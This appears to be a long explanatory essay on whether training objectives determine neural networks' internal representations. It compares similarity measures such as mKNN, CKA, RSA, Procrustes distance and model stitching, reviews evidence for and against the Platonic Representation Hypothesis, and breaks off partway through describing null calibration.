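# Do Training Objectives Fix What Neural Networks Learn Inside? The Evidence from Representational Convergence

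## What does it mean for two networks to share a representation?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It passes an input, such as an image or a sentence, through a series of layers and produces an output, such as a label or a prediction of the next word. A training algorithm sets the weights, starting from random values and adjusting them repeatedly until the network's outputs on a set of examples score well on a chosen numerical measure, called the training objective or loss. Nobody specifies what the middle layers should do, and it is hard to work out what they actually do.

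Networks from separate training runs often turn out alike inside. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) go further and propose that networks are converging to a shared statistical model of reality. If they are right, the training objective may already explain what networks learn, and nobody would need to examine the inside of each one. Whether that follows depends first on what "alike" means, and researchers have used the word for several quite different things.

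### Layers, representations and kernels

A network with $L$ layers is a chain of functions, each working on the output of the one before:

$$f = f^{(L)} \circ f^{(L-1)} \circ \cdots \circ f^{(1)}$$

Each neuron in a layer produces one number per input, called its activation. The layer's representation of an input is the vector of all these activations. For 1,000 photographs, a layer of 512 neurons produces a table with 1,000 rows, one for each photograph, and 512 columns, one for each neuron. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than thirty similarity measures, uses this table as the basis for comparison.

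Two such tables resist direct comparison. Column 7 in one network has nothing to do with column 7 in another, since the order of neurons is arbitrary, and the two layers may not even have the same number of neurons. A common way round the problem is to compare the inputs with each other inside each network first. For every pair of inputs, take the inner product of their vectors: multiply the matching entries and add up the results. The number is large when both vectors are long and point in similar directions. These numbers fill a square table, the kernel or Gram matrix:

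$$K(x_i, x_j) = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j) \rangle$$

The kernel for 1,000 photographs is a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, however wide the layer, so two kernels over the same inputs can be compared entry by entry. The method also works for networks that take different kinds of data. Huh and colleagues give a photograph to a vision model and its caption to a language model, and treat the two as one input. However, a kernel does not show what each neuron did.

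### Four things that shape a trained network

Training is a search for a function that makes the average loss small. In symbols:

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, x_i)$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the training objective. For an image classifier, it might be a formula that gives a higher value when the network assigns a low probability to the correct label. The data are the $N$ examples in the sum. The architecture, which is the number and kind of layers and how they connect, determines the set $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that training can search. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) describes $\mathcal{F}$ as a set of networks with the same structure but different weights.

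The expression leaves out the training procedure, which covers how the search proceeds: the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes), the size of its steps, the number of examples it handles at a time, and the way the initial weights are drawn. Procedure matters because many functions in $\mathcal{F}$ may do about equally well, and the formula does not determine which one a run will reach. Even with the whole recipe fixed, runs still vary in their random seed, the number that determines the initial weights and the order of the data, and a new seed gives a new network. Weight decay, which steadily pulls every weight towards zero, is a borderline case. Engineers can write it as an extra term in the loss, but it belongs with the procedure because it concerns how to train rather than what task to train for.

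The objective also needs to be distinguished from the data, because an objective in the strict sense contains very little. A classifier for birds and a classifier for lorries can have exactly the same loss function and differ only in their training images and labels. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observed in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that the code defining an object-recognition network and its training runs to less than 100 lines, while the trained network has millions of weights, and most of the information in those weights comes from the world through the data. For example, an adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns tend to hold them. This knowledge is presumably not innate, and no loss function contains it.

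### The argument from likeness to the objective

Laid out in steps, the short cut runs like this:

1. Networks from separate training runs end up alike inside.
2. Something that the runs have in common must cause the likeness.
3. What they have in common is the training objective.
4. So the objective explains what is inside the networks.

Every step of the argument from convergence can fail. The claim that networks end up alike depends on a particular measure applied to particular inputs, and the strength of that measure limits what the argument can explain. If two networks agree only on which photographs are near neighbours of each other, the argument can explain at most those neighbour relations. It can't explain the distances between photographs, what individual neurons respond to, or how the networks get from photograph to label.

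When two representations score as similar, there may be no real likeness to explain. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some measures give positive scores to unrelated representations. If the likeness is real, its common cause may still lie outside training. Raw photographs already resemble one another to various degrees, in brightness or colour for example. Two layers that barely alter their inputs will both preserve that pattern and will look alike for that reason alone.

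Crediting the objective alone is the weakest step in the argument, at least on the evidence people usually cite for it. Separate training runs tend to share data, or draw it from the same internet, and they use a handful of architectures and one family of optimisers. The Platonic hypothesis, as Huh and colleagues word it, concerns networks "trained with different objectives on different data and modalities". If those networks converge, they do so without sharing an objective in the strict sense. Their explanations for convergence involve several factors. Networks that must do many tasks have fewer solutions open to them, which depends on the objective and data together. Larger networks are more likely to reach a shared optimum, which depends on architecture. Deep networks lean towards simple solutions, perhaps because of weight decay or something less explicit in how networks fit data.

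Different losses can have nearly the same best solution. In that case, a defender of the view that objectives fix what networks learn could use "the objective" to mean the broader goal that the losses all serve, such as predicting the world well. This is reasonable, but it changes the explanation, because the best predictor of the world depends mainly on the world, which a network learns about only through its data.

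Lillicrap and Kording are the most distinguished supporters of the last step, from cause to explanation. They argued that people best understand networks through the recipe that produces them, and that describing the trained weights may be hopeless. Someone who knows the recipe can change it and predict some of the effects, whereas the weights alone are of little use beyond the one task they already solve. But the objective is only one part of their recipe, alongside the learning rule and architecture, and the network also depends on data that nobody can summarise. Lillicrap and Kording also conceded that knowing the recipe doesn't enable anyone to say how the network tells a cat from a dog. Even a complete account of why a network has its internals might not explain how they work, or vice versa.

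### Levels of sameness

*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) describes two extremes. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every training run produces its own incompatible internal representations. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's line that happy families are all alike, all successful networks learn roughly the same ones. Most possibilities fall between these extremes, partly because two networks can be the same at one level and different at another.

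Outputs are the most accessible level of comparison. Two classifiers are the same at this level if they give the same answers to the same inputs, but matching outputs imply very little about the networks' internals. Klabunde and colleagues point out that networks with matching outputs may use dissimilar representations, although networks with different outputs must also differ in their representations at some layer, unless the final layer alone accounts for the difference. Two networks may also agree on a test set because its inputs are easy, and disagree on unusual ones.

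By the loosest standard, two networks share an internal representation if they agree on which inputs are closest to which. Requiring all distances between inputs to match is stricter. It guarantees that each input has the same neighbours in both networks, but two networks can agree on every input's neighbours and still place whole groups of inputs at different distances from each other.

Sharing individual features is different from having the same distances between representations. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve or the presence of fur, often with one neuron or one direction in the space of activations. Rotating the whole cloud of representations preserves every distance, but it can spread what one neuron carried across many. Two networks could also have the same features at different strengths, and their distances would then differ.

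Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, distinguished geometry from features more precisely. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few candidate features from a large dictionary. What they call translation requires that an input's code in one network's dictionary, decoded with the other network's decoder, reproduce the other network's representation of that input. Concept consistency requires that the same input activate the same dictionary entries in both networks, one for one. In theory, each property implies the other if the autoencoders reconstruct perfectly and no two codes decode to the same vector. Real sparse autoencoders have more dictionary entries than dimensions, so different codes can decode to the same vector. In the paper's tests, training for either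 property did not reliably produce the other, so being able to convert one network's representations into another's does not show that the two share a list of features.

Two networks can detect the same features and give the same answers but use different algorithms, or sequences of steps from input to output. Suppose both must decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, and both detect whether each position holds a 1. One might switch its running answer between "even" and "odd" at each 1, while the other counts all the 1s and checks the total at the end.

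Weights are the strictest level of comparison. Two networks with the same architecture and weights compute the same function in the same way, so they also match at every other level. Networks trained from different seeds almost never have identical weights, so the realistic question is whether their weights match after the neurons are reordered. Huh and colleagues cite evidence that networks of the same architecture often come close to this. Comparing weights across different architectures hardly makes sense.

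If two networks have equal weights, they match at every other level too, and if they have equal distances, they have equal neighbours. Few other implications hold, and the levels can't be ranked in a single order. Evidence that two networks match at one level doesn't show that they match at another unless something further connects the two.

### Neighbours and kernels: mKNN and linear CKA

Two measures carry most of the debate about convergence. Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap, or mKNN, works on neighbour relations. For each input $i$, list its $k$ nearest neighbours in network $X$ and its $k$ nearest neighbours in network $Y$, and record the share that the two lists have in common. Then average over all $n$ inputs:

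$$\mathrm{mKNN}_k(X, Y) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_X(i) \cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

A score of 1 means that every input has the same $k$ neighbours in both networks, in any order. Huh and colleagues set $k$ to 10 and used samples of about 1,000 inputs. When comparing vision and language models, they first rescaled every vector to length one, so that only its direction counted. Gröger and colleagues' definition allows any measure of distance.

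Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, works on the whole kernel. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought it into the comparison of networks. Take the two tables of activations and subtract from each column its mean, which gives $X_c$ and $Y_c$. Linear CKA is then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert X_c^{\top} Y_c \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X_c^{\top} X_c \rVert_F \; \lVert Y_c^{\top} Y_c \rVert_F}$$

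where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ means the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared agreement between every neuron of one network and every neuron of the other. The same number comes out of a calculation on inputs instead of neurons: write each centred kernel as one long list of numbers and take the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The score runs from 0 to 1. It depends on how large the similarities are as well as on their order, and pairs of inputs far from the average weigh most.

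A small example shows how much the two measures can differ. Suppose a layer has a single neuron, so each input's representation is one position on a line. The example uses ordinary distance because rescaling to length one would put all positive positions at the same point. Network A puts six inputs at 0, 1, 10, 11, 20 and 21. Network B puts the same inputs, in the same order, at 0, 1, 20, 21, 10 and 11. Both networks group the inputs into the same three close pairs, but the second and third pairs swap positions.

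Every input's nearest neighbour is its partner in the pair, in A and in B alike, so mKNN at $k = 1$ is exactly 1. For CKA, subtract the mean position, which is 10.5 in both networks. A becomes −10.5, −9.5, −0.5, 0.5, 9.5, 10.5, and B becomes −10.5, −9.5, 9.5, 10.5, −0.5, 0.5. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up gives 201.5. The squares of either list add up to 401.5. With one neuron per layer the formula reduces to

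$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{201.5^2}{401.5 \times 401.5} \approx 0.25$$

So the same two networks match perfectly by one standard measure and poorly by the other. The mKNN score also depends on $k$. At $k = 2$, each input's second neighbour comes from outside its pair and differs between the two networks, so mKNN drops to 0.5.

Linear CKA can also be high when mKNN is low. If one network places eight inputs at 0, 1, 3, 4, 100, 101, 103 and 104, and another places the same inputs at 0, 3, 1, 4, 100, 103, 101 and 104, linear CKA is above 0.999 because the gap between the two clusters is much larger than the distances within them. Yet no input keeps its nearest neighbour, so mKNN at $k = 1$ is 0. A high score on either measure therefore doesn't rule out complete disagreement on what the other measures.

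Huh and colleagues chose mKNN after finding only a very weak trend with CKA, even among models of the same kind of data. They defended the choice by saying that the exact similarity between an orange and Bill Gates may not matter. That is reasonable if the hypothesis is about which things are alike. It fits less well with the idea of a shared model of reality, which would presumably include how far apart unlike things are.

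### Rankings and rigid fits: RSA and Procrustes distance

Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed representational similarity analysis (RSA) in neuroscience in 2008 to compare sets of measurements such as brain recordings. The experimenter computes a dissimilarity for every pair of inputs in each system, lists the dissimilarities for each system, and correlates the two lists, usually by rank. RSA thus measures how closely the two systems match in how they order the pairs, from most alike to least alike. The six inputs above make fifteen pairs, and the rank correlation between their distances in A and in B is about 0.32.

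Procrustes distance takes the representations themselves, turns or reflects one cloud of points until it lies as close as possible to the other, and measures what is left over:

$$d(X, Y) = \min_{Q} \lVert X - YQ \rVert_F$$

$Q$ ranges over all rotations and reflections. On a line, the only choices are to leave B alone or flip it. Leaving it alone gives the smaller distance, which is 20. Gröger and colleagues turn the distance into a similarity by dividing it by the overall size of one centred cloud and subtracting the result from 1, which gives about 0.002 here.

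| Measure | What it compares | Changes that leave the score alone | Score for the six inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| mKNN, $k = 1$ | Lists of nearest neighbours | Rotation, reflection, shift, uniform scaling, and any distortion that keeps the neighbour lists | 1 |
| RSA, rank correlation of distances | Order of all pairwise distances | Rotation, reflection, shift, uniform scaling, and any distortion that keeps the order of distances | 0.32 |
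| Linear CKA | Centred kernels | Rotation, reflection, shift, uniform scaling | 0.25 |
| Procrustes, as a similarity | Positions after the best rotation | Rotation and reflection, and shift if the clouds are centred first | 0.002 |

The entries for mKNN and RSA are based on Euclidean distance. If mKNN uses only the directions of the vectors, as in Huh and colleagues' comparisons of vision and language models, shifting all the vectors by the same amount can change an input's neighbours. If RSA uses correlation to compare inputs within each network, as Kriegeskorte and colleagues did, rotating the vectors can change the score. The four scores also have different scales, so 0.32 on one does not mean slightly more agreement than 0.25 on another.

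### Which differences should not count

Every measure of representational similarity ignores some differences between networks. Nearly everyone agrees that it should ignore the order of the neurons, but researchers disagree about which other differences should count.

One might want to ignore every invertible linear change, meaning any mixing and stretching of the neurons' activations that another linear map can undo. The next layer's weights can always compensate for such a change. If $A$ is the change, $X$ the activations and $W$ the next layer's weights, then replacing $X$ by $XA$ and $W$ by $A^{-1}W$ leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Canonical correlation analysis, an older statistical technique, ignores all such changes. Kornblith and colleagues argued that this ignores too much. They proved that when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are test inputs, any measure that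 ignores these changes gives the same score to all representations of full rank, which makes it useless for layers that wide.

Their other objection is that gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting weights, does not treat all linear versions of a representation alike, because it fits the directions of largest variation first. Those directions also come out similar across random seeds, which suggests that the amount of variation along them carries information. But if the initial weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction, as they commonly do, training on rotated activations follows the same range of paths as training on the originals. They therefore recommend ignoring rotation and uniform scaling but counting other linear changes as differences.

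Bansal and colleagues doubted that rotation is the right boundary either. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way is mathematically a rotation or reflection of the data, so it leaves CKA unchanged, even though it destroys the spatial layout that an image network relies on. Conversely, adding 1,000 columns of random numbers to a representation lowers its CKA with the original, even though later layers could discard them. Both happen because CKA compares two sets of points without accounting for what the rest of the network does with them.

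### Stitching one network to another

Model stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi introduced in 2015, brings the rest of the network in. The experimenter takes the early layers of one trained network, freezes them, and connects them to the frozen later layers of another through a small trainable layer, the stitch. If the hybrid performs well, the later layers can use the foreign representation. Bansal and colleagues measure the result by the stitching penalty. Let $r$ be the early part of one network, $A_{>\ell}$ the part of network $A$ above layer $\ell$, and $S$ the set of stitches allowed:

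$$\text{penalty} = \min_{s \in S} \mathcal{L}(A_{>\ell} \circ s \circ r) - \mathcal{L}(A)$$

The choice of $S$ determines which differences the test ignores. If $S$ contains only reorderings, the test ignores only reordering, and if it contains all linear maps, the test ignores any linear change. For image networks, Bansal and colleagues used a linear map that treats every position in the image alike and cannot move information between positions, so shuffled pixels still count as a difference. Without a stitch, even two copies of the same network would fail to connect if the neurons in one were reordered. Retraining all the later layers would make the test too permissive, since those layers can learn to do well on almost any input. As a check, Bansal and colleagues stitched in the early layers of an untrained network with random weights, and the penalty was high, especially at later layers.

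The stitching penalty is measured in interpretable units, such as percentage points of accuracy, and it can depend on direction, since A may fit into B when B does not fit into A. Its results can differ sharply from those of CKA. In one comparison, two networks were trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, but one learned with the labels and the other mostly without them. CKA between the two ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, while the stitching penalty never exceeded 3%.

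The drawback is that the penalty depends on the task, so it can change even when the two representations stay the same. In the six-input example, if the later layers of network B only need to separate the first pair from the rest, positions from network A work and the penalty is zero, because the first pair lies below 5 in both networks. If those layers must tell all three pairs apart, the hybrid gets at most four of the six inputs right. B puts the third pair in the middle while A puts the second pair there, and a linear stitch can stretch, shift or flip the line but cannot change which pair is in the middle.

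In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) stitched together layers from different depths of small image networks. The hybrids reached high accuracy even when the sending layer came much later in its network than the receiving layer did in its own, although one would not expect the representations at such different depths to match. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the stitch finds activations that lead to the right answers but differ from those the receiving layer normally gets. If so, a low penalty is good evidence that one network's early layers carry what the other's later layers need for the task, but much weaker evidence that the two networks represent their inputs in the same way.

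## What evidence shows separately trained networks growing alike?

The simplest way to look for convergence is to train the same network several times, changing only the random seed. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) did this with four image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The classifiers' accuracies fell within 0.2 percentage points of each other. For each neuron in one network, Li and colleagues searched the same layer of another for the neuron whose activations correlated with it most strongly. In the first layer, many neurons had a close match but some did not, with correlations ranging from nearly 1 for the best pairs to about 0.3 for the worst.

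Later experiments changed more than the seed. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, stitched together classifiers trained on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of scene photographs. The hybrids still performed well, especially when the join came early in the network. Bansal and colleagues returned to networks that differed only in their seeds and stitched them at every layer. The error rose by at most 3 percentage points, although CKA between such networks was sometimes as low as 0. They also found that early layers from a network that was wider, trained longer, or trained on more data could improve a weaker network, as one would expect if better networks learn better versions of the same thing.

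According to Huh and colleagues, Kornblith and colleagues found that larger networks trained on CIFAR-10 resembled each other more than smaller ones did.

Moschella and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, removed the trainable stitch altogether. They chose a set of reference inputs, called anchors, and described every other input by its similarity to each of them:

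$$r(x) = \big(\cos(f(x), f(a_1)), \; \ldots, \; \cos(f(x), f(a_m))\big)$$

Here $a_1$ to $a_m$ are the anchors, and each entry is the cosine of the angle between two representations. If one network's representations are a rotated or rescaled copy of another's, both networks give the same list for the same input. A decoder that takes these lists as input can then work with a different encoder without further training. In one test, an encoder trained on English worked with a decoder trained on French. This works only if the angles between inputs and anchors are similar enough in the two networks for the task.

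### Better vision models are more alike

Huh and colleagues brought this work together in 2024 and asked whether networks become more alike as they become more capable. They collected 78 vision models. Of these, 49 were ResNet-18s, which are small convolutional networks, all trained with the same contrastive objective, which pulls together the representations of two versions of the same image and pushes those of different images apart. They differed mainly in their training images, many of which were synthetic. Another 11 were larger ResNets, also trained contrastively, and one was an untrained ResNet with random weights. The remaining 17 were vision transformers, a newer architecture, trained with objectives that included classifying images, filling in hidden patches and matching images to captions.

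Huh and colleagues tested the 78 models on 19 tasks by training a linear classifier on each model's representations for each task. They counted a task as solved if a model reached 80% of the best score among the 78. They then grouped the models by the number of tasks solved and computed the average mKNN within each group, using 1,000 photographs from Places. The more tasks a group of models solved, the more similar their representations were.

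This is good evidence that capable vision models resemble each other more than weak ones do, but much weaker evidence about why, because the models differed in architecture, data and objective as well as capability. A network trained on synthetic patterns, for example, will presumably do badly on photographs and also differ from networks trained on other patterns. The strong models may also have other things in common, such as training on large sets of natural photographs.

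### Images and their captions

More surprisingly, Huh and colleagues claim that vision models resemble language models that have never processed an image. They took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and gave the images to vision transformers and the captions to language models from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA). For each pair of vision and language models, they computed mKNN between every layer of one and every layer of the other, and kept the highest score.

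They measured language skill by how well a model predicts ordinary web text. Language models' resemblance to the vision models rose roughly linearly with this skill. Better vision models also resembled language models more. The two groups had very different data and objectives, though all the models were transformers. CLIP, a vision model that learns by matching images to captions, resembled the language models most, as expected. Further training to classify ImageNet photographs, which changed both its task and its data, reduced that resemblance.

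However, the highest scores were only about 0.16 out of 1. With ten neighbours per input, an image and its caption shared fewer than two of their ten nearest neighbours on average. Two random lists would share about 0.1 of a neighbour, for a score of about 0.01, so the overlap exceeds this simple chance baseline, although keeping the best of many layer pairs raises the score expected by chance. Huh and colleagues noted the low score themselves and left open whether the rest of the gap is noise or major unexplained differences.

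They also found that language models more similar to DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels or captions, did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. This fits the hypothesis, but a generally better language model would probably score higher on both the similarity measure and the tests anyway.

One reason for the low scores may be that captions leave out most of what is in a picture. The caption "a dog on a beach", for example, doesn't give the dog's breed. To test this, Huh and colleagues had a language model shorten long, detailed image descriptions to various lengths. Similarity between the vision and language models rose with caption length. Only the text changed, not the networks, so a similarity score partly reflects how much information the two test inputs share.

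A smaller experiment on colour also suggests that the similarity comes from the data. Huh and colleagues counted how often pairs of colours occur close together in CIFAR-10 photographs, then laid out the colours so that those that often occur together were near each other. This layout used only the counts, with no neural network. They made a second layout from language models' representations of 20 colour words. Both layouts roughly resembled a standard chart of how people perceive differences in colour. In this case at least, a structure that language models learn was already present in simple statistics of photographs.

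Neighbour overlap describes where a network places its inputs, but not whether it uses those positions to produce its output. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) examines vectors that affect the output. For each word a language model can produce, or each class in an image classifier, it finds the hidden-layer vector that most increases the model's tendency to give that answer. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, approximately maps one model's vectors onto another's, including those for words and classes left out of the fit. Adding a rotated vector from a text-only model to one image region inside a model that handles both images and text changes which object the second model identifies there. This match is stronger than shared neighbours, and the intervention shows that it affects behaviour. But it concerns vectors for words and classes, so it doesn't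 mean that representations of whole images and captions are also related by a rotation.

### Translating between text models without paired texts

Every comparison so far requires knowing which inputs correspond. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, avoided this requirement for text embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector and place texts with similar meanings close together. Suppose we have a million vectors from model A and a million from model B, all for different texts, so we have no matching pairs to compare. If the two clouds of vectors have the same distinctive shape, we should still be able to fit one onto the other, much as we could fit an unlabelled outline of Italy onto a map of Europe.

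Their method, vec2vec, trains a translator to meet four requirements at once. A second network, trained to tell translated vectors from the target model's real ones, should be unable to do so. Translating a vector to the other model and back should return the original, and so should mapping it into the shared intermediate space and back. Translation should also preserve the inner products between vectors.

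Jha and colleagues tested the translator by translating a new text's vector from A to B and checking whether the nearest real B vector belonged to the same text. A random guess among the 8,192 candidates would almost never be right. The table gives the range of results. Its first three rows cover only pairs of text-only models built on different pretrained networks (T5, BERT or RoBERTa).

| Test | Candidates | Cosine similarity to the correct vector | Correct text ranked first |
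|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and Wikipedia answers, as in training | 8,192 | 0.74 to 0.87 | 82% to 100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 0.67 to 0.85 | 53% to 100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 0.66 to 0.85 | 1% to 60% |
| Questions and answers, to or from CLIP's text vectors | 8,192 | 0.62 to 0.78 | 0% to 72% |

Pairs of models built on the same pretrained network are less informative. Three of the models derive from BERT, and comparing vectors among these three identified the right text at least 99% of the time without translation.

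The first row is striking because the translator had no matching examples and the untranslated vectors did no better than random guessing. For this to work, the two sets of vectors would have to share much of their overall shape, not just a few neighbours. The results on medical records are weaker. Cosine similarities hardly fell, but for several pairs the translator picked the right record only about one time in ten, or less. It seems to place unfamiliar text in roughly the right part of the space without being able to tell similar records apart. The results for CLIP are also mixed, and they cover only its text vectors, so they don't show translation between pictures and words.

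Training of this kind is unstable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. A single good translation is enough to show that the two shapes match, though the instability would matter to someone who wanted a reliable tool.

This experiment bears more directly than Huh and colleagues' on whether networks grow alike because they share an objective. Jha and colleagues restrict their hypothesis to networks with the same objective and the same kind of data, and let the architecture and the particular dataset vary. But all the models learned from human-written text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the shared objective from the effect of regularities that any large collection of such text would contain.

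### Galaxies and brain recordings

Astronomers have an independent description of galaxies, which can help test whether networks are converging on a model of reality. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) gave images and light spectra of the same galaxies, from different instruments, to eleven families of models. Only two of the families had trained mainly on astronomical data. With each model's weights fixed, the researchers trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of the activations, to predict three physical properties from galaxy images: redshift (a measure of distance), stellar mass, and the rate of star formation relative to that mass.

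Models that predicted the physics better also tended to have higher mKNN, after a correction for chance. When Borrell and colleagues compared models of neighbouring sizes within a family, the rank correlation between mKNN and physics accuracy was about 0.7 in each of three sky surveys. CKA showed no significant trend.

The evidence on size is weaker. An earlier version of the study, by Duraphe, Smith and colleagues, concluded that similarity generally rises with model capacity. In the revised version, mKNN rose with size in 60 of 96 comparisons, where chance would give 48. The main exception was the DINOv3 family, where it rose in only 9 of 27. The smaller DINOv3 models were trained to imitate one very large teacher, and the larger these students were, the more they resembled the teacher and the less they resembled other models. This suggests that models converge on what they are trained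 to match, although the DINOv3 models differ in other ways too. Borrell and colleagues left DINOv3 out of their later tests, so the correlations of about 0.7 do not cover it.

*Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues, 2026) followed up with 36 models and examined every layer. All 139 comparisons showed more shared neighbours than chance would produce. But larger models were not more similar after accounting for architecture, survey and representation width.

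They also tested whether shared neighbours are useful in practice. They trained a probe to predict redshift from a model's representations of one survey's images, then applied it unchanged to the same model's representations of another survey's images of the same galaxies. Within a single survey, the probes had an average $R^2$ of 0.50, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Across surveys, $R^2$ was negative for all 31 models, with a median of −1.43. The test is demanding because even a constant shift between the two sets of representations could ruin the predictions. Still, it shows that two sets of representations can have similar neighbourhoods even when predicting a physical quantity requires a different probe for each.

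These studies vary less than they may appear to. When both inputs are images, the same network with the same weights usually processes both, and only the telescope differs. Such a comparison shows how one network handles two views of a galaxy but gives little evidence about whether separate training runs converge. The comparison with spectra does involve a separately trained network. Borrell and colleagues again found that mKNN rose with accuracy on the physics in that comparison, but the slope was about a fourteenth of that for infrared images from the James Webb Space Telescope.

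*The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 separately trained models of EEG, the electrical activity that electrodes record on the scalp. The models came from five families with different architectures, training data and objectives, and all processed the same recordings of six people watching a television comedy. The researchers graded each model by how well its representations predicted standard features of the signal. As a control, they repeated the comparisons with one model's series of representations shifted in time, so that the two series no longer matched moment by moment. Similarity exceeded this control in all 78 comparisons by mKNN and in 75 of 78 by CKA.

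Within each family, models that captured the signal better were more similar to models from other families, by both measures. The number of weights did not consistently predict similarity. When Waehner and colleagues compared the EEG models with language models that processed descriptions of the scenes, better EEG models had higher CKA but not consistently higher mKNN, which is nearly the reverse of the pattern for galaxies. This reversal is weak evidence because there were so few models and participants, but it counts against a general rule that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours and not on overall geometry.

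Research comparing language models with brain scans also gives mixed evidence about the effect of size. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies and concluded that larger and better models tend to match brain activity more closely. But one of those studies, by Lin and colleagues, found that the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed after controlling for the length of their vectors.

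### Models that predict what happens next

A world model is a network that predicts how an environment will change after an action. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used world models for a more controlled experiment. In each model, an encoder with fixed weights turned camera images into features, and a predictor learned to forecast the next features from past features and actions. The predictors all had the same transformer architecture and loss formula, and they trained in the same five simulated environments, with tasks such as pushing a block or moving a rope. Only the encoder varied. Some encoders were vision transformers trained with different objectives, and one was a ResNet.

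Li, Ma and colleagues took the predictor with the best overall performance as a reference and tracked how similar the others became to it over ten passes through the training data. Predictors whose encoders were other kinds of vision transformer grew more similar to it in most environments. Existing similarity between the encoders does not fully explain this, because after one pass the predictors were usually less similar to the reference than their encoders were to its encoder, and similarity often rose again with further training. The rise did not continue steadily, and scores sometimes fell in longer runs.

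The predictor with the ResNet encoder stayed far from the reference throughout. Li, Ma and colleagues attribute this to the difference between convolutional networks and transformers. But the ResNet version also performed worst in four of the five environments, so a defender of the Platonic hypothesis could reply that it was never good enough to converge.

Although the predictors shared a loss formula, their objectives also differed because each had to predict the features of its own encoder. The ResNet version therefore had different targets from the others, so its failure to converge doesn't show that networks with identical objectives can end up different. The loss formula alone can't explain why the others converged, since the ResNet version used it too.

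## How much of that likeness survives stricter measurement?

Most evidence for convergence consists of similarity scores that rise as models become larger or more capable. Such a rise means little if scores between unrelated networks would rise too. Gröger and colleagues showed that this happens with several common measures, for two reasons.

### Why larger networks can score higher by chance

One reason is width, the number of neurons in a layer. In a finite sample, two unrelated neurons agree or disagree slightly by luck, and because CKA squares these agreements before adding them up, both kinds of luck count as similarity. Suppose two unrelated layers have $d_X$ and $d_Y$ neurons, whose activations have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated within each layer. Over $n$ inputs, the expected total is

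$$\mathbb{E}\left\lVert \tfrac{1}{n-1} X_c^{\top} Y_c \right\rVert_F^2 = \frac{d_X d_Y}{n-1}$$

because each pair of neurons contributes $1/(n-1)$ on average and there are $d_X d_Y$ pairs. CKA then divides by the size of each layer's own kernel, but this does not cancel the effect. If both layers have $d$ neurons of this kind, the chance score is about $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 inputs, that gives 0.5 for layers of 1,024 neurons and 0.89 for layers of 8,192. Chance scores for real networks are usually lower because their neurons' activations are correlated.

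The problem remains even when the layers are related. If half of the variance in each layer comes from a shared signal, CKA would be 0.25 with unlimited inputs. Gröger and colleagues proved that with a fixed number of inputs, CKA instead approaches 1 as the layers widen. In a very wide layer, random vectors have nearly equal lengths and lie nearly at right angles. Both kernels are then almost the same table, with one large value repeated along the diagonal and values near zero elsewhere.

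Width has no such effect on mKNN. If two representations are unrelated, each neighbour on one list has a $k/(n-1)$ chance of appearing on the other, so the expected score is also $k/(n-1)$ at any width.

The other reason is depth, because Huh and colleagues kept the best score over all pairs of layers. Two 24-layer models have 576 pairs to compare and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so a high score by chance is more likely in deeper models. When Gröger and colleagues simulated pairs of models whose layers were all unrelated random numbers, the best CKA score was higher with 128 layers than with two. Deeper models also tend to be wider, so the two effects usually occur together.

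### Null calibration

Their remedy, null calibration, measures what the same procedure would have found if the two networks had nothing to do with each other. For a vision model and a language model, it works as follows:

1. Compute the score to be reported, such as the highest CKA over all pairs of layers.
2. Shuffle which caption goes with which image, using the same shuffle at every layer. Compute the score again, including the search for the best pair of layers.
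3. Repeat the second step a few hundred times.
4. Sort the real score together with the shuffled ones, and take the value at the 95th percentile as the threshold $\tau$.
5. Rescale the real score $s$ so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0\right)$$

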